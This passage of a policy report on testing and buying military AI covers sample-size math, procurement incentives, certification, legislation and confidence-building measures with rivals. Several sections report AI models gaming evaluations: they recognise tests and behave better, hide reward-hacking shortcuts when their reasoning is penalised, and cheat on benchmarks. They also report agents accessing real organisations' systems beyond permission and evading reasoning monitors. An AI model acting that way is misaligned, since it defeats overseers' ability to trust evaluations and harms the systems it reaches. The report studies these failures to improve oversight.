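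To make trials cheaper, Wallin suggests that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common simulation tools, including shared models of the enemy. He would also revise safety rules for tests, because crashing an uncrewed aircraft does not endanger a pilot. Both changes would help with the sample-size problem. A common simulator would make suppliers' results easier to compare, but it would also let every supplier tune its product to the same unrealistic details. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports that an autonomous dogfighting program from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, easily beat a human pilot, but the fight took place in a digital simulation.

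The same article reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned that fear of losing to China could lead the military to cut testing short. He said systems would then fail in battle, where "the adversary always gets a vote". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, similarly criticized four Pentagon contracts for commercial AI models. She said that testing normally takes much longer than the contracts seemed to allow, and that published results suggested the models would fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems.

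Better tools won't help much if nobody has time to use them. But they do make it easier to be careful, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this was one of the most effective ways to make a race safer.

### Failures that more trials may not catch

The sample-size formula is valid only if a system behaves the same way in a trial as in use. Language models may behave differently in a trial even if the testers reproduce the battlefield perfectly.

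CNAS's *Off Target* argues that misalignment needs its own tests, separate from those for ordinary unreliability. An unreliable system makes scattered mistakes and may recover from them, but a misaligned one can take many consistent steps toward the wrong objective and may counteract attempts to correct it. In Withers, Kim and Chiu's example, an imperfect logistics algorithm wastes some supplies, while a misaligned one is more likely to create a systematic weakness across the force. A count of failures doesn't show this difference. Ten late deliveries in 1,000 are a nuisance if they occur at random, but could lose a battle if they all leave the same unit without ammunition.

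Misalignment can also produce good scores. In one experiment, researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects by having people watch it through a camera and rate its attempts. The arm learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp. More trials with the same camera would only have produced more good ratings.

Unlike the arm, some language models can recognize when they are being tested. On certain evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, while its predecessor did so less than 10 percent of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often. So 3,000 trials without a failure may show only how such a model behaves when it recognizes a test.

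Later models show the same problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which examined the model's internal workings as well as its answers. In 43 percent of the audit's transcripts, recognizing a test appeared to influence the model's choices, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

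A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task they could complete by cheating, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But testing the two versions with that line in the prompt would have greatly overstated the newer one's advantage.

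Many military systems don't have this problem. A network that only sorts images can't recognize a test, although it can still learn the wrong patterns from its training images. The worry applies mainly to language models that plan, write code or control other software. Withers, Kim and Chiu also concede that some of the experiments on misaligned models used contrived situations, and that the worst behavior had so far appeared only in experiments.

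They recommend test environments that closely imitate real national security systems, which would be harder for a model to recognize as tests. They also propose control evaluations, in which a team of people plays the part of a misaligned model. The team gets the access the model would have, such as email or code repositories, and tries to do damage without setting off the safeguards. This avoids the recognition problem because the people are trying to cause harm whether or not they know it is a test. But it measures the safeguards, so the ministry still doesn't learn how often the model itself would misbehave.

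### How a bad measure encourages concealment

A badly chosen measure can make a system worse while its scores improve. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which sometimes reveals plans to cheat. *Off Target* warned in March 2026 that penalizing such reasoning could hide misalignment instead of reducing it, and that government tests that penalize the reasoning may push developers in that direction.

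Google found this in one of its own training runs, a small one that did not contribute to any released model, and described it in October in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results: open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related words appeared, fell by 61 percent. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

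If the 26 percent rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46. A ministry that judged the model by its reasoning would have recorded a large improvement while hidden shortcuts quadrupled. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model continued to discuss shortcuts about as much as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

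*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* supports the same conclusion. Researchers penalized models for drifting too far from their original behavior during training. The models still learned to cheat, while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains the general problem in terms of incentives. Suppose a model gains *g* by breaking a rule and loses *k* if a monitor catches it, which happens with probability *q*. On average, the model gains by breaking the rule whenever *g* > *qk*. If the gain is 1 and the penalty is 5, the model does better by obeying if the monitor catches more than 20 percent of violations. But training can also teach the model to avoid the monitor. If that cuts detection from 30 to 10 percent, the same penalty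 no longer deters violations. Baum thinks better monitors help but only lead to a contest between monitor and model, in which more training may make the model less safe.

Scores on finished tasks can also mislead unless someone checks how the model got them. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a set of cybersecurity problems and audited each attempt. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but 37 percent of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up published answers. Excluding those passes, the success rate was 26.1 percent. Cheating made some models' scores up to five times too high. Clear instructions and a threat of automatic failure cut cheating from 33 to 8.5 percent overall but made four models cheat more.

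A ministry should therefore check outcomes independently and reserve the model's written reasoning for diagnosing failures. It should also avoid penalizing a supplier because its model's reasoning mentions misconduct, since logs that show bad reasoning give testers more information than spotless ones.

### Agents outside the conditions their testers expected

Anthropic reported four incidents in 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. The models also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its released products.

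Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts of exercises where a model might have reached the internet, or about one run in 23,500. If testers had picked 3,000 of those runs at random, they would have had an 88 percent chance of missing all six. The failure was rare because the conditions for it were rare. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, with internet access deliberately turned on, the same model went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

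Anthropic's checks before release had found no sign of misbehavior this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its intended limits. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. When researchers edited the record to make the evidence clearer, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but usually carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 instead correctly identified its target as a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no permission.

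Armed forces often train on the same equipment they use in war, so an AI agent could mistake one for the other. A planning agent that wrongly concludes it is in an exercise could send a real order, and the opposite mistake could do as much damage. Testers should give an agent contradictory clues about whether it is in an exercise, tasks it can't complete within the rules, and a clear way to stop and ask for help.

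Monitoring could fail in the same conditions. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behavior, which is a good reason to judge an agent by its actions.

Newer models did better in the recreated exercise, taking severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time. But they did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar doubt about the UK institute's test, with Anthropic and the institute disagreeing about whether newer models had improved or had just recognized the test. A military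 buyer would face the same uncertainty about any supplier whose scores improved between versions.

None of these systems was a weapon. The models were also told to attack something in the exercises, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. But armed forces want some of their agents to attack, so the exercises are closer to military work than most commercial tests.

### A sample plan for a target-recognition system

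The plan below is for software that finds military vehicles in drone imagery and passes its findings to a human operator. The thresholds are examples, and a ministry would set its own based on how much damage a failure could do. The trial counts come from the formula above, at 95 percent confidence.

| Quantity | Test | Threshold | Known way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Testers show it new scenes containing only harmless vehicles | None in 2,995 scenes, to rule out 1 in 1,000 | Set the software to flag almost nothing |
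| Missed targets | Testers show it new scenes containing one target each | None in 299 scenes, to rule out 1 in 100 | Set the software to flag almost everything |
| Resistance to deception and jamming | An independent team tries new decoys, altered images and interference | The team needs at least ten working days to find a method that works repeatedly | Train only against decoys from earlier tests |
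| Resistance to tampering | Testers secretly alter training data or model files | The supplier's checks catch all 29 changes, to rule out missing 1 in 10 | Look only for the kinds of change used before |
| Behavior without a data link | Testers cut the link at random moments | The software follows the agreed fallback in all 299 trials | Switch to the fallback at the slightest interference |
| Time to recover | Testers crash the software or corrupt its data | All 59 recoveries take under five minutes, to show that at least 95 percent will | Stop the clock when the screen comes back, before recognition works |
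| Effect of updates | Testers rerun a fixed set of scenes and add some new ones | No result gets worse, or the full test starts again | Describe a major retraining as a minor fix |

The supplier should have to pass the tests for false alarms and missed targets with the same software version and settings, because it can pass either test alone by making the software useless. The fallback test similarly needs a count of how often the software switches to its fallback when the link is working well enough.

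Tests of this size are feasible because software can process stored images in seconds. For 12 combinations of terrain and weather, the false-alarm test needs about 36,000 scenes, a large but manageable collection. Flying a drone 36,000 times is impractical, so testers would have to fly a small sample and check whether the results match those from stored images. If they don't, the larger number of stored scenes adds little.

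A plain image recognizer can't detect that it is being tested, but a language model might. If the supplier adds a language model to rank targets or advise the operator, testers should compare its behavior in announced tests, disguised tests and records of actual use. If its behavior differed, the announced results would not be sufficient evidence on their own.

The test scenes have to stay secret from the supplier, which can otherwise train on them, and from the enemy, who could use them to work out which conditions the testers never tried.

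## Buying on reliability

Good test results give a careful supplier an advantage only if they help it win contracts. A ministry that compares only purchase prices can end up paying more for a less effective weapon.

### The cost of a completed mission

Suppose a ministry is choosing between two attack drones. One costs $50,000 and completes 40 percent of its missions when the enemy jams its signals. The other costs $80,000 and completes 80 percent. Each drone flies once, so a completed mission costs the price divided by the completion rate:

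$50,000 / 0.4 = $125,000, and $80,000 / 0.8 = $100,000.

For $10 million the ministry can buy 200 of the cheaper drones and expect 80 completed missions, or buy 125 of the more reliable ones and expect 100. The more reliable drone would be the better buy at any price below $100,000.

These figures depend on the conditions. The table assumes that both drones complete 90 percent of their missions when nobody jams them.

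| Conditions | Cost per completed mission, $50,000 drone | Cost per completed mission, $80,000 drone |
|---|---|---|
| Every mission jammed | $125,000 | $100,000 |
| No jamming | $56,000 | $89,000 |
| Every mission jammed, and each launch costs another $20,000 in crew time and explosives | $175,000 | $125,000 |
| Every mission jammed, but a drone that succeeds comes back to fly again | $75,000 | $20,000 |

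If each drone flies once and launches cost nothing extra, the better drone is the cheaper choice only when the enemy jams more than 77 percent of missions. Including the extra launch costs lowers that threshold to 63 percent. An enemy who learns that the ministry bought the weaker drone also has a reason to jam more often. Reliability matters most for reusable equipment, because each failure then destroys a drone that could have flown again.

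### Writing reliability into a contract

A ministry can reward reliability at every stage of a purchase, starting with the requirement. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), advises governments to write testable and enforceable requirements before they invite bids. For the drone, a requirement might be to complete 70 percent of 20-kilometer missions against a jammer of a stated power. The report also advises buyers to ask whether they need AI at all. For example, a drone that trails an optical fiber has no radio link to jam and may do the job without AI.

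A requirement can also limit the damage from a failure. Scharre's CNAS commentary compares two cyberweapons that spread far beyond their targets. Stuxnet reached computers in 150 countries, but its designers built in safeguards that prevented collateral damage. Russia's NotPetya had no such safeguards and did $10 billion of damage.

Goussac and Boulanin recommend that the ministry publish acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and test protocols in the tender, so that suppliers can design for them from the start. The ministry can also demand each bidder's full test record, including failures. Talking to suppliers early helps the ministry learn what is possible, but Goussac and Boulanin warn that suppliers may then shape the requirement to suit what they already sell.

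Whether extra reliability helps a supplier win depends on how the buyer scores bids. Under a common American method called "lowest price technically acceptable", the buyer sets a minimum standard and takes the cheapest bid that meets it. If the minimum is 40 percent, the $50,000 drone wins, and the other supplier's spending on reliability doesn't help its bid. The $80,000 drone would win if the ministry scored bids by cost per completed mission under jamming.

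The scores need to be based on enough test flights to compare the drones. If the better drone completes 16 of 20 test missions, its true completion rate could be from 56 to 94 percent at 95 percent confidence, which puts the cost of a completed mission between $85,000 and $142,000. After 80 successes in 100 flights, the cost range narrows to between $92,000 and $113,000, entirely below the cheaper drone's $125,000.

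A supplier may build its competition entry with more care than the drones it later delivers, so acceptance testers should pick drones at random from every batch. They might fly ten under jamming and accept the batch if at least seven complete the mission. A batch with an 80 percent completion rate would then pass 88 percent of the time, and one with a 40 percent rate only 5 percent of the time. Goussac and Boulanin insist that governments have their own testers, or outside ones they trust, instead of accepting a supplier's assurances.

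Payment terms can keep suppliers competing on reliability after the ministry awards a contract. If a completed mission is worth $125,000 to the ministry, each extra percentage point of reliability is worth $1,250 per drone. The more reliable drone in the example costs $30,000 more for 40 extra points, or $750 a point. A bonus between $750 and $1,250 a point leaves both the supplier and the ministry better off. The ministry can also withhold part of the payment, as the Pentagon did in 2024 when it accepted F-35 fighters whose new software was not ready for combat but held back about $5 million on each.

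Many companies now sell AI as a service and update it continuously, so the contract has to cover updates. It can require the supplier to pay for retesting after each update and to keep the previous version ready in case the new one is worse. A supplier that pays for retests has a reason to send fewer, better updates. But it may also put off urgent fixes, so the ministry should pay for retesting those itself.

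Finally, the buyer needs a way to withdraw a system that fails. According to Goussac and Boulanin, the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and remedies. A threat to withdraw a system is weak if nobody else can supply a replacement, so the buyer may have to pay a second supplier to stay ready. The buyer can also count a supplier's failures against its next bid.

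### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on January 9 as a memo from Pete Hegseth to senior leaders. Hegseth expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future. He argues that commercial models are improving so fast that the department cannot work with ones that are "months or years old". He also thinks the United States must use its advantages, including its computing industry, its private capital and two decades of combat data. He believes small teams that put AI in operators' hands and collect feedback within days will improve it faster than central planners can.

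That last argument is partly about reliability. A force that updates quickly can repair a fault before the enemy exploits it, and a faster update might have saved 28 lives at Dhahran in 1991. But Hegseth also accepts that haste will cause some failures. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", without defining alignment.

Several of Hegseth's orders change how the department buys AI. Suppliers must make it possible to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, which is to be "a primary procurement criterion". Another is "model objectivity", by which he means that a model answers truthfully without ideological tuning. Contracts must allow "any lawful use", a condition that led to a dispute with Anthropic. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. Hegseth also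 lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and he created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

Reliability is not one of his primary criteria. The measure of mission impact may capture some of it, since a tool that often fails should eventually score badly. But most of the evidence for that score will come from peacetime, when no enemy is jamming the system or feeding it false data. The 30-day deadline also leaves little time for tests. A three-week run on one test rig, like the one needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, would leave nine days for everything else. Four rigs could finish in just over five days, so a department that wants new models within a month has a good reason to buy more rigs.

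Other parts of the strategy would help a buyer who cares about reliability. One project is to speed up simulation, which could make large tests cheaper. Hegseth also requires modular designs, so that another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help. That makes it easier to drop a supplier whose component fails.

In the CNAS commentary, Scharre says the strategy "rightly focuses on speed" but that assurance processes "will need to catch up". He blames slow adoption on bureaucracy, acquisition rules and military culture, and calls it a fallacy to blame ethics policies. If he is right, the department could save months on paperwork and contracting and use a few weeks of that time for tests. But Scharre does not propose a way to make this happen. The department reports deployment speed every month, while the strategy sets no comparable measure for assurance.

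### The "new iron triangle"

Project managers traditionally describe speed, cost and capability as an "iron triangle", in which a program can have two but not all three. *The New Iron Triangle*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that with AI, cost matters less than it did and reliability has taken its place. A single F-35 costs more than $100 million, while a Pentagon contract with a leading AI company is worth nearly $200 million a year and gives access to models that can do thousands of jobs. The paper argues that the Pentagon has chosen speed and capability over reliability.

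ARI wants Congress to require AI systems to meet benchmarks for reliability, security and assurance before operational use. It cites the Littoral Combat Ship as a warning. The Navy based the ship on commercial designs and postponed early experiments to save time and money. The program then ran late and over budget, the ships could not do their main job, and the Navy began retiring them after less than a decade.

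ARI also argues that reliability can speed up a program, which conflicts with the triangle, where speed and reliability compete. Its example is Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that put developers, security staff and IT operators in one team and delivered war-planning software within months. Both claims can be true, depending on when a team tests. Testing during development can prevent expensive repairs later, but a test added at the end delays delivery. Planning software is a favorable case, though, because its users can report a fault the same day and no adversary is jamming it.

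ARI models certification on the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft. That system has made flying very safe, but it also shows why the tester must be independent. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that pilots had not been told about forced the planes' noses down. ARI's proposed "vendor certification" would repeat the mistake if vendors did the certifying.

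Goussac and Boulanin take a position between Hegseth and ARI. They think governments can buy quickly and responsibly if they design the process for both, for instance by naming who is accountable at each step of a rapid series of upgrades. They found little public evidence that governments had done so. In 2023 the Pentagon set out, through its Replicator program, to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Officials said the program followed existing rules on safety and ethics, but Goussac and Boulanin could not establish how those rules worked on such a schedule. Their evidence comes from documents, interviews and a workshop, so it can show where a check would fit but not how many failures the check would prevent.

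### What happened after the *Thresher*

The US Navy has used mandatory certification for more than 60 years. On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought a pipe joint had probably burst and flooded the engine room. During the submarine's last stay in the shipyard, workers had checked 145 of its brazed joints with ultrasound and found 14 percent substandard. If the others were similar, more than 400 of its roughly 3,000 joints were substandard.

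The Navy began the SUBSAFE program the same year. It covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out and help it surface after flooding. Builders must keep "objective quality evidence" for each part, a record of a measurement or test that someone else can check. A new submarine cannot begin sea trials until the Navy accepts this evidence, and anyone who later opens a certified system must document the work and restore the certification. The manager in charge of cost and schedule cannot waive a technical standard. A separate engineering authority sets the standards, and another office audits compliance.

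Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat from 1915 to 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE-certified, because the Navy had put off part of the work to get it back to sea sooner. The Navy has never lost a certified submarine at sea.

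The comparison makes the program look better than it was because the earlier period includes two world wars and some very primitive submarines. Between 1945 and the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost only three submarines: *Cochino* to a battery fire, *Stickleback* to a collision, and *Thresher*. SUBSAFE was designed to prevent only losses like that of *Thresher*. But better technology alone does not explain the improvement, since the Soviet and Russian navies have lost at least five submarines at sea since 1968. Their fleet was larger for much of that time, so this comparison is rough too.

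The figures are still good evidence that a navy can enforce a strict standard for decades without falling behind its main rival. But a certificate does not cover every hazard. SUBSAFE deals with flooding, so it could not have helped in 2012, when a shipyard worker set fire to USS *Miami* and damaged it so badly that the Navy scrapped it.

The stability of the certified product is the hardest part to copy for AI. Shipyards rarely alter a finished hull, and engineers understand how steel behaves under pressure, but a neural network might need a new certificate after each retraining. A ministry could avoid some of this problem by certifying only a narrow set of parts, as the Navy did. For instance, the mechanism that lets an operator stop a weapon can be ordinary code, separate from the AI model. Engineers could test it thoroughly once and leave it alone while the model changes.

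### What Congress has required

Hegseth's board can waive the Pentagon's own rules but not an act of Congress, so testing rules are safer if Congress writes them into law. Congress makes such rules mainly through the national defense authorization act, which it passes every year to set military policy. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, examines the 2026 act, which became law in December 2025.

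| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1533 | Write a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, and guidelines for evaluating ones it may buy | Framework by June 1, 2027, and assessments of major systems by January 1, 2028 |
| 1535 | Set up a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI, including how to evaluate it and reduce its risks | Report by January 31, 2027 |
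| 1513 | Write security rules for AI contractors, covering threats such as insiders, poisoned data and tampering | Progress report by June 16, 2026 |

Section 1533 matters most to a buyer, because suppliers can compete on a test only if they all take the same one. But Congress set no minimum performance, and the first assessments aren't due until two years after the act became law. By then, AI companies will have replaced most of today's models several times. The duty to assess "major" systems covers only those with at least 500 users a year, and Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. The duty would cover a popular writing assistant but might not cover a targeting tool for a single headquarters.

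The committee under section 1535 has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. As of June 30, 2026, nothing public showed whether the Pentagon had set it up by the April deadline. Its work could still shape what the department buys, but Basumallik and colleagues fear it may become "a box-checking exercise" unless members of Congress keep asking about it.

Section 1513 comes closest to a penalty, because the Pentagon must apply the security rules to contractors through its purchasing regulations or by similar means. Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of the rules against how much they would slow AI development. Officials who follow the January strategy will probably give a lot of weight to the delay.

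Section 6603 separately requires the intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI, according to Lawfare. It also requires benchmarks for publicly available models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, as Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions in the Annual US* reports. A supplier that sells the same model to the armed forces and the intelligence agencies may therefore face two sets of tests unless officials coordinate them.

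The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on December 8, before Congress had passed the 2027 act. The committee's June draft had gone much further than the 2026 act. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the draft's criteria for testing autonomous weapons and its central record of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have had to check that these weapons work against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, which would have left it hardly able to do the extra work. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

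The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, includes sections on a test and evaluation repository, regional test hubs and test corridors for small drones. If these sections become law, they could make testing easier to arrange, which would weaken one of the main reasons for skipping it.

### CMMC and JSP 936

The Pentagon already uses certification to protect information on its contractors' computers. For years contractors promised to follow its security rules and mostly checked their own compliance. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requires them to prove compliance to win a contract. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, which a company checks itself. Level 2 has 110, and for most work involving sensitive information an outside assessor must check them every three years. Level 3 adds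 24 more, which government assessors check. The Pentagon began putting CMMC into contracts in November 2025 and planned to phase it in over three years, with outside assessments for Level 2 starting in November 2026.

CMMC makes it harder for a rival to steal a well-tested model, but it does not test whether the model resists doctored images or planted instructions, a gap that section 1513 could fill. It is also pass or fail, so a company gains nothing by exceeding its required level. Such certification keeps out the worst suppliers, but the rest have no reason to compete on security unless the ministry also credits it when scoring bids.

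Britain's broader rule, JSP 936, is a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024 that covers every defense project that includes AI. Goussac and Boulanin report that each part of the ministry then named a senior officer to make sure it had the right processes. Earlier in 2024, the ministry adopted a purchasing model that limits equipment programs to five years and digital ones to three. Under this model, it plans to field a basic version quickly and improve it with experience. The model does not specify how the ministry's commitments on responsible AI affect a purchase, so JSP 936 can bind a project team without helping a more careful supplier win the contract.

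A newer British pilot comes closer to doing that. In November 2025 the ministry launched the AI Model Arena, which compares AI models on performance, reliability, robustness and security. If buyers use the results to award contracts and keep the test material secret, suppliers will have a reason to improve all four.

### Prizes and research programs

Prizes reward results without requiring the government to choose a supplier in advance. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle could finish a 142-mile desert course fastest. None got further than about seven miles, and DARPA kept the money. The next year it offered $2 million, and five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. The rules favored reliability because a vehicle had to finish the course to win, however fast it was.

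The military was slow to buy what the prize had produced. Congress had set a goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, but the armed forces fell far short. Google hired leading members of the teams and started its self-driving car project in 2009. Teams will compete once for a prize, but they need the prospect of orders to keep improving afterward.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, rewarded security directly. Teams built systems that found and repaired software flaws without human help, and the winner received $4 million. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. DARPA marked teams down for inaccurate submissions, so they could not win by submitting large numbers of guesses.

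Research programs suit problems that no supplier can yet solve. In the 2010s DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program paid researchers to rewrite critical software for drones and prove mathematically that it had certain security properties. In 2015 professional hackers spent six weeks attacking an uncrewed helicopter that used some of this software. DARPA had given them access to one part of the helicopter's computer, but they could not take control of the rest. Goussac and Boulanin note that such proofs are hard to apply to machine learning. They work better for the ordinary software around an AI model, including the code that limits what the model can do.

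The House text for 2027 includes a pilot program of prizes for military purchasing needs. For the drone in the example, a prize could go to the team with the lowest cost per completed mission against a jammer that none of the teams had seen before. A promised order for 1,000 drones would probably attract more serious competitors than the prize money would.

### When rewards go wrong

The most obvious drawback of testing is delay. Suppose the ministry has $10 million a month to spend on drones. Under constant jamming, that buys 80 completed missions a month with the cheaper drone and 100 with the better one. In a one-year war, the better drone completes fewer missions in total if testing delays it by more than 2.4 months. In a five-year war, that threshold rises to a year.

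A defense ministry can buy a cheaper drone now and switch to a better one when it is ready. This makes sense if a failure would only waste a mission. But if an air defense system may shoot down friendly aircraft, the ministry should wait until it has been tested, unless the enemy's missiles are already a greater danger.

Certification can also drive out small firms, because much of its cost is the same for every company. The Pentagon estimated that a Level 2 outside assessment under CMMC would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. That is more than 10 percent of revenue for a small company with $1 million in defense sales over that period, but about 0.1 percent for a larger one with $100 million. These figures exclude the cost of improving security. A ministry that wants new companies to compete can pay for their first assessment or let them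 use its test ranges.

Rewards can fail too, and the Pentagon has a long record of paying them for poor results. In 2005 GAO estimated that the department had paid $8 billion in award fees on the contracts studied, largely regardless of how the programs turned out. Officials often gave contractors a second chance to earn fees they had missed. Warranties did little better. Congress made them compulsory for major weapons in the 1980s, but in 1996 GAO found that the military got back about $1 in direct benefits for every $19 spent on the warranties GAO reviewed. Congress repealed the requirement the following year.

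In the best-known recent case, the Pentagon paid the F-35's contractors hundreds of millions of dollars in incentives to deliver on time, but in 2024 the aircraft arrived an average of 238 days late. GAO found that Lockheed Martin could deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of its fee. The House text for 2027 has a section on carrying out GAO's recommendations on these fees.

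A bonus for reliability could fail in the same way. The safest version pays only for results that independent testers have measured on drones they chose themselves, against a target the supplier cannot renegotiate after missing it.

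## Agreeing workable limits with rivals

A defense ministry can write tests into its suppliers' contracts, but it cannot impose them on a rival state. It can instead offer the rival a narrow limit that each side would keep to out of self-interest.

Such limits reduce the advantage of haste. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre quote Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, asking how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Suppose American and Chinese drones patrol the same stretch of sea, and each side fears that the other's drones will shoot first. Both then have a reason to field software that shoots sooner, even before they finish testing it. If both follow a rule that no drone fires unless fired at, faster software gains them much less in those encounters, even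 though they still compete everywhere else.

A rule of this kind can also reward reliability. A drone that strays too close because of a software fault breaks a safe-distance rule just as much as one whose commander sent it there. To comply, a state has to test its drones well or keep them away.

### A test for a good limit

A ministry can judge a proposed limit by asking whether both sides gain if both keep it, whether a breach would show, and whether keeping it would cost much if the other side cheated. The answers determine how much trust the limit needs. Suppose a state gains *b* if both sides keep the limit and loses *c* if it keeps the limit while its rival cheats. If *p* is the chance that the rival complies, joining is worthwhile when

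*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

If a state would lose nine times as much from its rival cheating on an agreement as it would gain from the rival complying, it has to be 90 percent sure the rival will comply before it joins. If it would lose only a tenth as much as it would gain, it needs to be only about 9 percent sure, so it can join even if it expects the rival to cheat.

A state risks less by agreeing to a limit when breaches are visible, because it can stop complying once it notices that its rival has cheated. Suppose a limit lasts two years, each side gains one unit a month if both comply, and a side that complies while the other cheats loses one unit a month. A state that would notice cheating after two months can expect to gain from complying if it is more than about 8 percent sure that its rival will comply, compared with 50 percent if it would never notice.

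The rival must also gain less from cheating than from complying. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of prize law, the old rules for stopping and seizing merchant ships. Surface warships could follow these rules, but a submarine had to surface to do so, which exposed it to attack. This led to unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. Horowitz and Scharre therefore prefer rules that a state hurts itself by breaking. For example, an army that refuses to take prisoners gives enemy soldiers a reason to fight to the end.

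Limits that pass the test do a state little harm when the other side cheats, but the state would often have kept them anyway, so agreeing to them may change nothing. The main exception is rules that coordinate behavior. For example, drivers who agree to keep to the right do change how they drive, and anyone who then drives on the left risks a crash.

### The CNAS menu of confidence-building measures

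A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a notification, a hotline or a shared rule of conduct, that lowers the risk of misreading a rival. Horowitz and Scharre describe 13 of them for military AI.

| Measure | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Promoting norms, such as published principles for military AI | They ring hollow if a state's conduct contradicts them |
| Talks between academics | They commit no government to anything |
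| Talks between militaries | Mistrust makes them hardest to arrange when they are most useful |
| A written code of conduct | Disputes over details can drive states into separate forums |
| Public statements that testing matters | A state may say this and not do it |
| Publishing how a military tests its AI | A rival may learn to build more effective weapons |
| International testing standards | Nobody can enforce or verify them, and they too may help a rival |
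| Joint civilian research on AI safety | The results may improve a rival's weapons |
| Rules for encounters between autonomous craft | They fail if a state gains by breaking them |
| Marking craft to show how autonomous they are | Rivals may misread a mark, or a state may fake it |
| Areas closed to autonomous craft | States may fear weakening their territorial claims |
| Human control of every nuclear launch decision | It rules out automatic retaliation, which some states may want |
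| No uncrewed bombers, fighters or submarines with nuclear weapons | Some states may want them to make retaliation more certain |

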